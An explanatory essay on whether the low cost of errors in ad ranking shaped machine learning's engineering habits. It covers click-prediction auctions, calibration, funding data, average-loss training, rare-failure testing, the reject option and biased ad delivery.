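# How tolerance for error in online advertising shaped machine learning's engineering culture and safety norms

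## What the claim says, and how machine learning chooses adverts

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in examples, without people writing every rule by hand. For about two decades, one of its main commercial uses has been ranking, which means choosing which search results, posts and adverts each person sees. Ranking systems make a huge number of choices, and a bad one usually costs a fraction of a cent. Some people in and around the field suspect that long practice at this work shaped the field's norms, the shared expectations, written or not, about what is normal or good enough. The norms in question concern how much error a team accepts, how freely it experiments on its users, and whether it releases a product first and repairs it later.

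The suspicion matters outside advertising because mistakes by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can do far more harm than a poorly chosen advert. If the companies that build them (frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) took their working habits from ranking, they may also have taken on a tolerance for error that no longer fits. Different people have stated different parts of this argument, and the five premises below join those parts into a reconstruction of the whole.

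### From page load to winning advert

When someone types a query into a search engine, the engine has to fill the space it sells to advertisers before the results appear. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google did this. Advertisers chose keywords in advance, and the system gathered the adverts whose keywords matched the query. An auction among these adverts then determined which ones appeared, in what order, and what each advertiser paid if the person clicked.

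*OmniPreRank* (2026), a paper on a working advertising system, reports up to 16,000 candidate adverts for a single request. Running an elaborate model on all of them would take too long, so engineers often use a lighter model first to narrow the pool. In the system that *COPR* (2023) describes, hundreds of adverts reach the main ranking stage and the person sees only the top few.

The auction uses two numbers for each candidate advert. One is the bid, the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The other is the probability that this person will click this advert, which a click prediction model estimates from what the company knows at that moment. This includes the words of the query, the text of the advert and its past record, and in some systems the person's age and gender, the time of day and the type of device. In the 2013 Google system the model was a logistic regression. It gave every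 feature a weight, added up the weights of the features present, and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model had billions of weights but used only a few hundred of them for any one advert on any one page.

The system then multiplies:

score = predicted click rate × bid

The advert with the highest score wins. When the search company GoTo introduced these auctions in 1998, it ranked adverts purely by bid, according to *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Management in Sponsored Search* (2018). A high bid earns the search engine nothing if nobody clicks, so the major engines all moved to weighting bids by estimated click rate. This ordering is also economically efficient if the estimates are exact. Real systems add further terms, but the core is still a learned prediction multiplied by an amount of money. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, a help page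 for advertisers, lists campaign goals and a quality score alongside the bid, and the system in *OmniPreRank* derives its bids from a prediction of how much the person will spend after clicking.

Because the prediction enters a multiplication, the probabilities have to be right on average, as well as putting the adverts in the right order of appeal. Among all the displays to which the model gives a 2% chance of a click, about 2% should end in one. Engineers call this calibration. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's later model for search adverts, gives the example of a search for "yarn for sale", where one shop's advert might have an estimated click rate of 15.3% and another's 10.4%. The auction uses the gap between those figures to set prices. It also has to compare each advert with showing no advert, which is often the better choice.

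Finally the person clicks or does not, and the system logs the outcome as a new training example. If p is the predicted probability of a click and y is the result (1 for a click, 0 for none), the model shifts the weights it used in proportion to p − y after each display. With a prediction of 2%, a display without a click lowers the weights by a step proportional to 0.02, and a click raises them by a step proportional to 0.98. These shifts balance when there are 49 displays without a click for every click, so that the true click rate is 2%. The prediction can therefore be usefully right only about a long run of displays.

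An advert that nobody sees produces no data, so the system must sometimes show adverts it knows little about to learn how good they are, and accept that some will do badly. It also never stops learning, because tastes and adverts keep changing. By 2022 Google's model was a deep neural network that had trained on more than a hundred billion examples and answered well over 100,000 requests a second. It still went through its examples in a single pass, in chronological order.

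### What one error costs

Take two adverts competing for one space. The model is right about B and slightly too hopeful about A.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Predicted value per display | True click rate | True value per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert A | $1.00 | 2.0% | $0.020 | 1.7% | $0.017 |
| Advert B | $1.50 | 1.2% | $0.018 | 1.2% | $0.018 |

Advert A wins when B should have. The loss is $0.001, which is negligible on its own. But a large system makes billions of predictions a day, and the same error over a billion displays comes to $1 million.

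This calculation assumes that winners pay their full bid. In many auctions, the winner pays only the minimum needed to keep its place. A would then pay $0.90 a click and bring in $0.0153 a display at its true click rate. If the model had been right, B would have won, paid about $1.42 a click and brought in $0.017 a display. The gap is slightly wider than when winners pay their full bid, but still under a fifth of a cent a display.

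The mistake also costs little to discover. A single display either gets a click or doesn't, so it can't show whether A's true rate is 2% or 1.7%. A gap of that size reaches two standard errors after roughly 7,400 displays. At a tenth of a cent lost per display, that comes to about $7.40. Few engineers in other trades can find a mistake this cheaply by leaving it in place while real customers use the product.

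In this setting, a single error matters little, but average performance is worth a great deal. Calibration gets so much attention because a consistent bias in one direction persists over a billion displays, while random errors largely cancel. Small gains in average performance justify a lot of work. Anil and colleagues mention many dozens of engineers seeking incremental progress on a single modelling task. McMahan and colleagues measured quality partly by how often a model ranks an unclicked advert above a clicked one, and a 1% cut in that error counted as large.

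Engineers can also accept slightly more error to save memory. In some of the models that McMahan and colleagues studied, half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples. Storing them took memory, so the team tried ignoring a feature until it had appeared a few times. One version saved 66% of the memory and made the error measure worse by 0.008%. They wrote that such rare features "can never be of any real use", which is a sound judgement for predicting clicks but would fit poorly in a field such as aviation, where investigators spend years on events that happened once.

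Advertising engineers can work this way and still be careful. The same team warned that an overall average can hide losses in particular countries or on particular topics, and built a tool to display results for hundreds of such slices. They also rejected some memory-saving methods because they lost too much accuracy. But the result for each slice is still an average over many displays, and the method doesn't require anyone to check how bad the worst single display could be.

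The example also has a weakness, because it counts the loss to the auction but not any harm to the person looking at the page. Someone who follows an advert into a fraud may lose their savings, yet the arithmetic above would count that display as a success because the person clicked. "Errors were cheap" is true of ranking errors as the ranking company measures them, but less clearly true of everything a ranking system can do to people.

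### The argument in five premises

The full argument runs as follows.

1. Machine learning's money and talent clustered in advertising and ranking.
2. Errors in that work were cheap.
3. The field's working habits formed under those conditions.
4. Those habits passed to the frontier laboratories.
5. The habits do not suit what those laboratories build.

These claims are of different kinds, and a person can accept some without the others. Revenue and staffing figures can settle much of the claim about money and talent. The claim about errors is that advertising is a low-stakes application, meaning that one wrong output does little harm and the system makes many outputs, so average performance is what matters. The worked example supports this claim, with the reservation about harm to users.

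The two middle claims are about causes, and they are the least certain. Engineers could have worked in advertising and had certain habits without getting those habits from advertising. University researchers who compete for the best score on a shared test also learn to care about averages, and web companies that never trained a model also release early and fix later. In a 2017 speech, Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, likened machine learning to alchemy, but such general criticism of the field's methods is not evidence that advertising in particular was the cause, even when it comes from inside a ranking company.

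The claim that the habits do not suit frontier models rests on tail risk, the chance of severe outcomes too rare to show up in an average. Suppose a system gives a slightly better answer a billion times and once gives decisive help to someone planning a mass poisoning. Its average still improves, so a team that judges it by the average will release it, even if the team follows its usual method correctly.

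This last claim does not depend on the history. If tail risk makes the habits dangerous, a critic who thinks the advertising story is a myth can still want them changed. The history does matter when choosing a remedy, because habits that people brought from an earlier job may yield to new training and different hiring, whereas habits that competition produces in every company will come back until the competition changes. Someone can also accept the history and reject the worry. A defender of early release can point out that no test before launch finds every fault, and that contact with real users reveals many of them quickly. That defence is plainly right in advertising, but for a frontier model it depends on how much damage a fault can do before anyone notices it.

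### Brooks's observation

The best-known short statement about errors that do little harm comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Brooks (2021) observed that nearly all successful uses of AI fall into two groups. In one, a human is "in the loop" to catch or correct the system's mistakes. In the other, "the cost of failure, should the system blunder, is very low."

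This supports the premise that errors did little harm, since advertising fits the description almost perfectly. Advertising arguably also has a person in the loop. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, a later post on Brooks's own site, gives the example of someone using a search engine, who looks down the list and ignores the bad results. A person who scrolls past an irrelevant advert is correcting the system in the same way, without being paid.

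The observation gives weaker support to the premise that the habits do not suit frontier models. If AI has mostly succeeded where mistakes did little harm or a human caught them, that success is little evidence of how it will do where neither condition holds. The later post adds that unless someone tightly limits where a system operates, it will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. Driverless taxis seem to be a counterexample, since they carry passengers through city traffic. Brooks replies that the two large services in San Francisco relied on remote staff who stepped in every couple of minutes. His reply may save the rule, but it stretches "in the loop" to include someone in an office miles away.

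Brooks's sentence describes which projects survived. It doesn't explain how habits form and spread, and it even suggests a rival account. Perhaps engineers everywhere had much the same tolerance for error, and the projects that could withstand errors prospered while the others failed. Advertising would then have selected for the habits without engineers learning them there. Both accounts predict a field full of people who are relaxed about single mistakes, so observing that attitude doesn't show which account is right.

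### Telling influence from resemblance

Evidence of four kinds would show that advertising influenced the frontier laboratories, as opposed to merely resembling them.

The most direct evidence is a traceable path: named people who moved from one kind of company to the other, or software or a written procedure that moved with them. Similarity alone is weaker evidence, even within one company. McMahan and colleagues remarked in 2013 that their training methods resembled one from Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. Shared code or engineers would settle whether one team borrowed from the other or both found similar ways to handle too much data for one machine.

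For the claim to hold, a habit must also appear in advertising before it appears in the laboratories, and preferably before it appears anywhere else they could have taken it from. Ideas moved from research into advertising too. The same Google team tried dropout, a technique from deep-learning research that randomly removes inputs during training, and found that it gave no benefit and usually made click predictions worse. So advertising and the laboratories may both have taken a shared practice from academic research.

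Features peculiar to advertising would be stronger evidence of its influence than habits that make sense anywhere. Scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can easily copy the same sentence correctly but are unlikely to invent the same error. A laboratory's habit of keeping an older version of its model ready in case of a fault is no evidence of advertising's influence, since any sensible software company does that. Anil and colleagues stress that a click rate, unlike a correct translation, is not a fixed truth. It drifts, and users' most recent behaviour is the only guide to it. A laboratory would be showing a trait of the advert business if it treated its users' latest reactions as the final word on whether an answer was good, even when the answer could be checked against facts.

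Lastly, the effect should be stronger where contact was closer. Laboratories that hired heavily from ranking companies should show the habits more than those that did not, and the same should hold for teams within a laboratory. This is hard to test because contact and commercial pressure tend to go together. A team that runs a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is likely to hire people who have run large consumer products, but it would face pressure to release quickly even without them. A fair comparison would need two teams with similar products and different backgrounds, and there are few frontier laboratories to choose from.

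## How much of machine learning's money and talent came from advertising

The premise that machine learning's money and talent clustered in advertising combines three separate claims. Advertising may have paid for the research. It may have employed the researchers to work on advert systems. Or it may have supplied the test, so that researchers counted an idea as good when it brought in more clicks or revenue. The first can be true without the other two, as with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google had owned its maker, DeepMind, since 2014, so advertising largely paid for the work. But the researchers weren't building advert systems, and they judged the program by whether it won at Go.

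People pick up working habits mostly from the work they do, whatever the source of their salary. An engineer who spends five years on click prediction learns every day that one wrong prediction hardly matters. A researcher at the same company who studies board games or protein structures may never learn that.

### Who paid

The evidence that advertising funded machine learning is strong for Google and Facebook, the two companies that matter most here. *Google 10-K*, the trade site Search Engine Journal's notes on Google's annual report for 2004, gives advertising's share of revenue as 99%. The breakdown for recent quarters comes from *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, the stockbroker James Sharp's copy of the accounts of Google's parent company. The early Facebook figure below comes from the prospectus for its 2012 stock market listing, and the later ones come from the annual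 results that the company, now called Meta, published in January (Meta, 2026).

| Company | Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 | about $3bn | just over $3bn | 99% |
| Alphabet | last quarter of 2024 | $72.5bn | $96.5bn | 75% |
| Alphabet | last quarter of 2025 | $82.3bn | $113.8bn | 72% |
| Facebook | 2011 | $3.2bn | $3.7bn | 85% |
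| Meta | 2024 | $160.6bn | $164.5bn | 98% |
| Meta | 2025 | $196.2bn | $201.0bn | 98% |

Advertising's share of Google's revenue has fallen because the company now also sells cloud computing, subscriptions and devices. Meta has hardly diversified. In 2025 it spent $57.4 billion on research and development, about twelve times its $4.8 billion in revenue from everything other than adverts. Some of that spending went on headsets and other hardware rather than machine learning. Not all of Meta's cash came from customers, because it also raised almost $30 billion in long-term debt that year, but the lenders were lending to a company with a very profitable advertising business.

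Alphabet's accounts also show how advertising can pay for research without directing it day to day. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes AI as "foundational to our advertising business for more than a decade", but records some central AI research, including the development of its frontier models, outside the division that sells adverts. In the last quarter of 2025 that division, which also sells subscriptions and devices, made an operating profit of $40.1 billion, compared with $5.3 billion for the cloud business. The corporate account that includes the central research lost $5.9 billion. The advert business therefore covers most of the cost of Google's frontier models, even though different people build them.

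Governments spent far less. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, puts Google's 2019 spending on DeepMind at roughly $1.5 billion. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend about the same on all AI in 2021, and the European Union $1.2 billion.

Money for the field also came from elsewhere. Microsoft, which earns most of its revenue from software and cloud computing, invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on investors' money and then on subscriptions and fees from business customers, and OpenAI added adverts to ChatGPT only later. So it is fair to say that advertising paid for Google's and Meta's research, but not for OpenAI's early years.

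### What the counts of people and papers show

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift of AI research from universities to companies. Brookings gives the main figures. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Over the same period, life-science companies hired between 30% and 40% of graduates in their field. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

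The same article tracks 20 benchmarks, shared tests that research groups use to compare their models. Companies, alone or with university partners, held the best result 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a comparison of companies' research, places Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the main measures. It also cites a finding that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without.

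Two of those three companies depended on advertising revenue, which suggests that advertising played a part, but the studies don't show how large a part. They count "industry" as a whole, which includes chipmakers, software firms and carmakers, so they don't distinguish a graduate who joins Google's advert team from one who joins a maker of medical scanners. If 70% of graduates go to companies, the published total would be the same whether 5% or 50% work on adverts.

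Other details in the data suggest that advertising was not the main employer of talent. The benchmarks Brookings names, on which companies gained their lead, cover image recognition, translation, language modelling, robotics and similar tasks, but not click prediction. Industrial AI research also predates Google's advertising business. More than a fifth of conference papers already had a company author in 2000, the year Google launched AdWords, its system for selling search adverts.

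Accounts from inside the advertising teams are more direct. In 2013 McMahan and colleagues described hundreds of active models at Google drawing on thousands of input signals, with many developers working on the signals at once. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, report that an advert-ranking operation of the kind Meta runs now has dozens of separate models, and that each attempt to improve one takes a senior engineer days to weeks. Gradient Flow's *Big Data and Advertising*, a post written around the time the advertising groups Omnicom and Publicis planned to merge in 2013, said advertising-technology companies had long been "at the forefront" of many data technologies. All this shows that advertising absorbed a lot of skilled labour, but nobody appears to have counted what share of the field's labour that was.

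### What the advertising teams published

The papers these teams wrote about their own systems are the clearest cases of research judged by advertising results. They contain real advances and show how large a gain a team thought worth having.

At Google, McMahan and colleagues treated a worsening of 0.6% in their main error measure as significant, in keeping with their view that a 1% cut was large. One change did far better than that. In the standard method, the shifts that a model makes to its weights after each display all shrink at the same pace as training goes on. The team gave every weight its own pace:

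step size for a weight = α / (β + √(sum of that weight's squared past gradients))

A gradient here is the prediction error, p − y, multiplied by the value of the feature, and α and β are constants that the engineers tune. The weight for a common word such as "shoes" receives many corrections, so its steps soon become small and it settles, while the weight for a rare brand name has received few and can still change quickly. Giving each weight its own step size cut the error measure by 11.2% compared with one shared step size. The idea is not specific to adverts. The paper explains it with ten coins of unknown bias, some flipped more often than others, and cites closely related work by other researchers.

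*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes click prediction at Facebook when the company had over 750 million daily users and more than a million advertisers. The paper combines two older techniques, decision trees and logistic regression. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort each display of an advert into a group, and these groups become the inputs to the logistic regression. The combination beat either technique alone by over 3%, which the Facebook team said had a significant impact on the whole system.

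Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, worked on the advert system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They wanted to know how a change would perform without building it and trying it on users, which typically took a couple of months. Their solution was to add a little randomness to the running system. Bing requires an advert to reach a minimum score before it can appear above the search results. The team multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about a half and one and three quarters, and logged what happened on 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate how a different policy would have done, they gave each logged page a weight:

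weight = probability of that multiplier under the new policy ÷ its probability under the policy in use

The average then gives more weight to pages that the new policy would have produced more often. To check the estimates, the team lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the measured results matched them closely.

The same paper has an example in which a more accurate click model probably loses money. The team compared 2,000 Bing pages where the top advert had a low predicted click rate with 2,000 where it had a high one. Users clicked the second advert 6.2% of the time on the pages with a weak top advert and 7.5% of the time on those with a strong one, so a strong top advert seemed to help its neighbour. But when the team split the pages by the second advert's own predicted click rate, the result reversed:

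| Second advert's predicted click rate | Clicks below a weak top advert | Clicks below a strong top advert |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| High | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on every advert, which hides how a strong top advert draws clicks away from the next one. A model that learned this would lower its predictions for second adverts on shopping searches. More of those adverts would drop to the side of the page, where few people click, and revenue would probably fall. Bottou and colleagues warn that another hidden cause could reverse the conclusion again. Still, the example shows that when models are judged by advertising results, an improvement in accuracy counts only if it also improves the business.

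They set no minimum for a worthwhile gain, but in their chart for one group of searches, the estimated value of the adverts ranges from 164 to 169 in arbitrary units, a spread of about 3% across all the settings plotted. Clicks varied far more over an ordinary day than between two versions of the system.

Gains are still small in 2026. Gao and colleagues had an AI agent propose and test changes to one of Meta's advert models, and their three main results are error reductions of 0.44%, 0.58% and 2.56%. The team compared language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for running the agent, so frontier laboratories now supply tools to advertising engineers. The percentages in these papers measure different things and can't be compared directly, but apart from Google's 11.2%, each team was working for gains of about 3% or less.

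### Progress that came from elsewhere

The research that led to frontier models was mostly judged by measures other than advertising revenue. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, an academic benchmark with no revenue attached, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, about two fifths lower than the next best entry's 26.2%.

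Advertising was slow to benefit from deep learning. Google's 2013 model for predicting ad clicks still had a single layer, and by the time a deep network replaced it, deep learning had already succeeded in other fields. At least for this method, influence ran mainly from academic research to advertising.

Speech recognition has a longer history, and the US defence department, IBM and Bell Labs did much of the early funding and research. Researchers there counted the words a system got wrong. IBM also pioneered statistical translation around 1990. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 and first tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. Advertising paid their salaries, but they scored the system by how closely its output matched human translations. DeepMind taught a program to play Atari video games in 2013, before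 Google bought the company.

The founders of the frontier laboratories fit the same pattern. Among DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis had designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of machine intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman had worked for a charity and in conflict resolution. Among OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Elon Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Sutskever came from Google Brain, and John Schulman came from doctoral research at Berkeley.

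Most of Anthropic's founders came straight from OpenAI. Before that, Dario Amodei had trained as a biophysicist, worked on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu and then joined Google Brain. Daniela Amodei had worked at Stripe, Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist, and Jack Clark had been a technology journalist.

None of these people became known for work on advertising systems, but Sutskever and Dario Amodei both drew salaries from companies that depended on search adverts for revenue. Founders are also a small sample. They can influence a company's culture, but the thousands of people hired later may have different backgrounds, as the former Meta staff at OpenAI do.

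Of the three claims, only the claim that advertising funded machine learning is well supported, and mainly for Google and Meta. Advertising employed many machine learning engineers, but showing that it employed most of the field's talent would require counting graduates by the team they joined, rather than by employer. The claim that advertising results were the field's main test is wrong for the research that led to frontier models.

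That rules out the idea that the people who invented modern AI learned to tolerate errors by ranking adverts. Advertising could still have influenced researchers who never worked on adverts, if the advert and ranking teams at their companies had already settled how to test a product, when to release it and what to do when it failed.

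## What counts as an acceptable error

Every machine learning team must decide which errors to accept. Teams usually give each error a number, called its loss, and judge a model by its average loss. This method suits click prediction very well, though it did not originate in advertising.

### Expected loss

A model's expected loss is what it loses per case in the long run. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, multiply its loss by its probability, and add up the results. A model that makes a $5 mistake in 10% of cases and no mistake in the rest has an expected loss of 50 cents. In a real task nobody knows the true probabilities, so engineers use the average over the examples they have collected:

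average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example m) / m

Training is a search for the model with the smallest average. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, "risk" being their word for expected loss.

The law of large numbers justifies the method for a single model chosen in advance, because the model's average loss over many examples settles near its expected loss. But training selects from an enormous number of candidates, and one of them may do well on the examples by luck. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that if the family of candidates is not too flexible for the number of examples, the average losses of all the candidates approach their expected losses together. The candidate that does best on the examples is then close to the best in the family. When examples are scarce, engineers restrict the family or penalise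 complicated candidates.

Most of modern machine learning rests on minimising average error. In Google's click model, the loss on each ad display was minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. The slope of that loss with respect to the predicted log-odds is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a click and y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each update used this slope to adjust the weights slightly towards a lower average loss. Language models begin their training the same way, but learn to predict the next piece of text instead of a click. The mathematics is some thirty years older than AdWords, so advertising can't have taught the field to minimise average loss, and at most it taught engineers that doing so was enough.

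### Varshney's definition of safety

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the IBM researcher Kush Varshney examined what the average leaves out by applying a definition of safety from the general engineering literature to learned models. This definition describes safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds some threshold, so a trivial nuisance is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected severity of harms when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be found out.

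Minimising average loss deals with risk but not with uncertainty. The training examples may come from different people or places than the cases the system will meet. Even examples from the right population may include no rare cases, and the model's answers to those cases then depend on its designers' assumptions. A system may also handle too few cases for its errors to average out. For a diagnostic model that a hospital will use on a handful of patients, Varshney cares less about the average error than about the largest. The loss also usually measures the distance between a prediction and a result, rather than harm such as loss of life or income.

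Rare cases show how far this departs from advertising practice. McMahan and colleagues discarded features too rare to affect the average. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. The model had almost no basis for a prediction, so the project sent such cases to a person for inspection.

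Varshney sorted applications into two types. In Type A, predictions support consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses, loan approvals and prison sentences. Type B covers low-stakes applications, such as choosing how much to compress a video stream, picking the top story on a web portal and recognising the sounds in recorded speech.

Varshney gave two reasons why average performance is enough for Type B applications. Their unwanted outcomes aren't severe enough to count as harm, and little uncertainty remains. A web portal, for example, can train on billions of examples, compare versions on live users and measure the average over millions or billions of clicks. The two reasons happen to coincide in the applications he looked at, but he points out that they are logically separate. A system with billions of examples could still do serious harm.

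That paper doesn't use advertising as an example, but Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss it directly. They decline to call it a safety issue when someone sees an advert for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one and ends up worse off, because the consequence is "delayed and only hypothetical". Varshney and Alemzadeh were trying to make machine learning safer and had no advertising business to defend, so their view supports the premise that errors in advertising did little harm, though that support depends on where they drew the line between safety issues and other harms.

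Much can depend on whose loss a team counts. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, using applicants' surnames improved the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points. This reduced the lender's loss but increased society's, because surnames there indicate religion and caste, and using them made the lending less fair.

General-purpose models don't fit this division well. ChatGPT may suggest a pasta sauce to one person and discuss a drug dose with another, so it belongs to both types, and nobody can assign it to just one before release.

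### Two faults with the same average

Suppose a system has one of two faults. The first occurs in 1 of 100 cases and costs $1 each time. The second occurs in 1 of 1,000,000 cases and costs $10,000 each time.

| | Frequent fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per case | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Failures expected in 10,000 test cases | 100 | 0.01 |
| Chance that 10,000 test cases show no failure | practically zero | 99% |

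Over a billion cases, either fault costs about $10 million. A company that pays the whole bill itself could reasonably treat them alike, and many web companies set an allowance for faults, known as an error budget. But the rare fault is harder to detect. A test of 10,000 cases can place the frequent fault's rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, but it will almost certainly miss the rare one.

A clean test still tells the company something. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

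upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At $10,000 a failure, that is an average loss of $3 a case, 300 times the true figure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and the system has to be much better than that target to be likely to pass. If its true rate is one in a million, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 3 million trials. At one in ten million, the chance is still 26%.

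These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Three million versions of the same few questions provide far less evidence than 3 million independent trials, and a random sample is a poor guide to how often someone deliberately searching for the failure would find it.

Advertising companies can easily run enough trials. Google's advert model handled 100,000 requests a second by 2022, and at that rate 3 million trials take half a minute. But these trials are on live users, so with the rare fault, somebody has already lost $10,000 by the time the company sees the first failure. The trials also count only if a failure would appear in the logs.

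Aviation is at the other extreme. American and European regulators ask that each catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner's systems occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this. They arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them.

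No manufacturer could demonstrate this by flying. By the 3/n rule, it would take 3 billion hours without the failure, and a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to reach that total. Manufacturers argue from the design instead. If two separate parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it is about one in ten billion per hour. This calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both parts, so engineers spend much of their effort looking for such causes, and regulators do not allow designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

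Software makes this reasoning harder. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two neural networks trained on the same data may well fail on the same inputs too. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could use testing to confirm that life-critical software was as reliable as aviation requires. Certifiers therefore consider both test results and how a team specified, wrote and checked its code.

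Varshney and Alemzadeh note that society accepts far more deaths from cars than from airliners, so a tolerable failure rate depends partly on what the public will accept. One in a billion is therefore not necessarily the right target for a chatbot. Aviation's method is still relevant, because evidence about failures that are too rare and too harmful to wait for has to come from something other than average performance in use.

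### Systems that decline to answer

Machine learning had an older way of handling costly errors, which was to let the system decline. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the rule for when it should. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing. Answering has an expected cost equal to the probability of an error times the cost of an error, and declining has a fixed cost, usually the wage of the person who takes over. The system should therefore decline when:

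probability of an error > cost of declining / cost of an error

If it costs a bank 10 cents to have a clerk read a cheque and $10 when a machine misreads one, the machine should hand the clerk any cheque it has more than a 1% chance of misreading. If a misreading costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Researchers call handing over uncertain cases the reject option.

In the 1990s, banks used automatic cheque readers on a large scale and had people handle the cheques the machines declined. In 1998 Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described a neural network that read the amounts on cheques. An automatic reader was worth having for banks once it could read half of all cheques with errors below 1% and pass the rest to people. On a test of machine-printed business cheques, the new system misread 1%, the same as an earlier system, but it read 82% correctly, up from 68%,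 and declined 17%, down from 31%. It was in commercial use from 1996 and read several million cheques a day.

The field had a working method for costly errors before online advertising matured, and some of the people who worked on such errors also worked on advertising. Bottou later did research on Bing's adverts, where he used different methods because errors had different costs. This is mild evidence that engineers can change their habits when the job changes.

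Chow's rule also explains why advertising had little use for the reject option. Suppose a wrong advert costs a tenth of a cent and a person would charge five cents to look at it. Review then costs 50 times as much as the error, and no probability can exceed 50, so the machine should never ask for help. Advert systems that show nothing do so because the adverts are worth too little, and doubt about an advert can even be a reason to show it. An engineer who dropped the reject option in this work was following the rule correctly. The argument about inherited habits therefore depends on whether engineers failed to bring the option back when errors became expensive.

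Letting a model decline cases when its confidence is low has its own weakness. Varshney warns that a model's confidence score means little in regions where it had few training examples. The score may be high there even when the prediction is wrong, so a rule that relies on low confidence will miss the cases that most need a person. He recommends sending any rare combination of features to a human, regardless of the score.

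### Adverts for jobs and homes

All these calculations count only the harm caused by errors, but some of the worst complaints about ranking systems concern accurate predictions.

There was already evidence about job adverts when Varshney and Alemzadeh set the matter aside. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran simulated web users who differed only in the gender they declared to Google. A career-coaching service's advert for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was Google's system, the advertiser's choices or competition from other adverts. Google replied that advertisers can choose whom they want to reach.

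In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and requested the same audience for each, so that the advertiser's targeting could not explain differences in who saw them. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, for lumber work 90% male and 72% white, and for taxi companies 75% Black. They found skewed delivery of housing adverts too. Facebook's system had predicted who would respond to each advert and used those predictions to decide who saw it.

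These displays may all have been successes by the measure in the worked example of adverts A and B. A woman who misses one advert for a lumber job loses almost nothing, and she may not have wanted the job. But if the system makes the same choice for every woman, it reproduces the division of labour that anti-discrimination law was meant to reduce. To find the harm, someone has to compare the audiences of whole campaigns rather than examine displays one at a time, and nothing in the click log would prompt them to do that.

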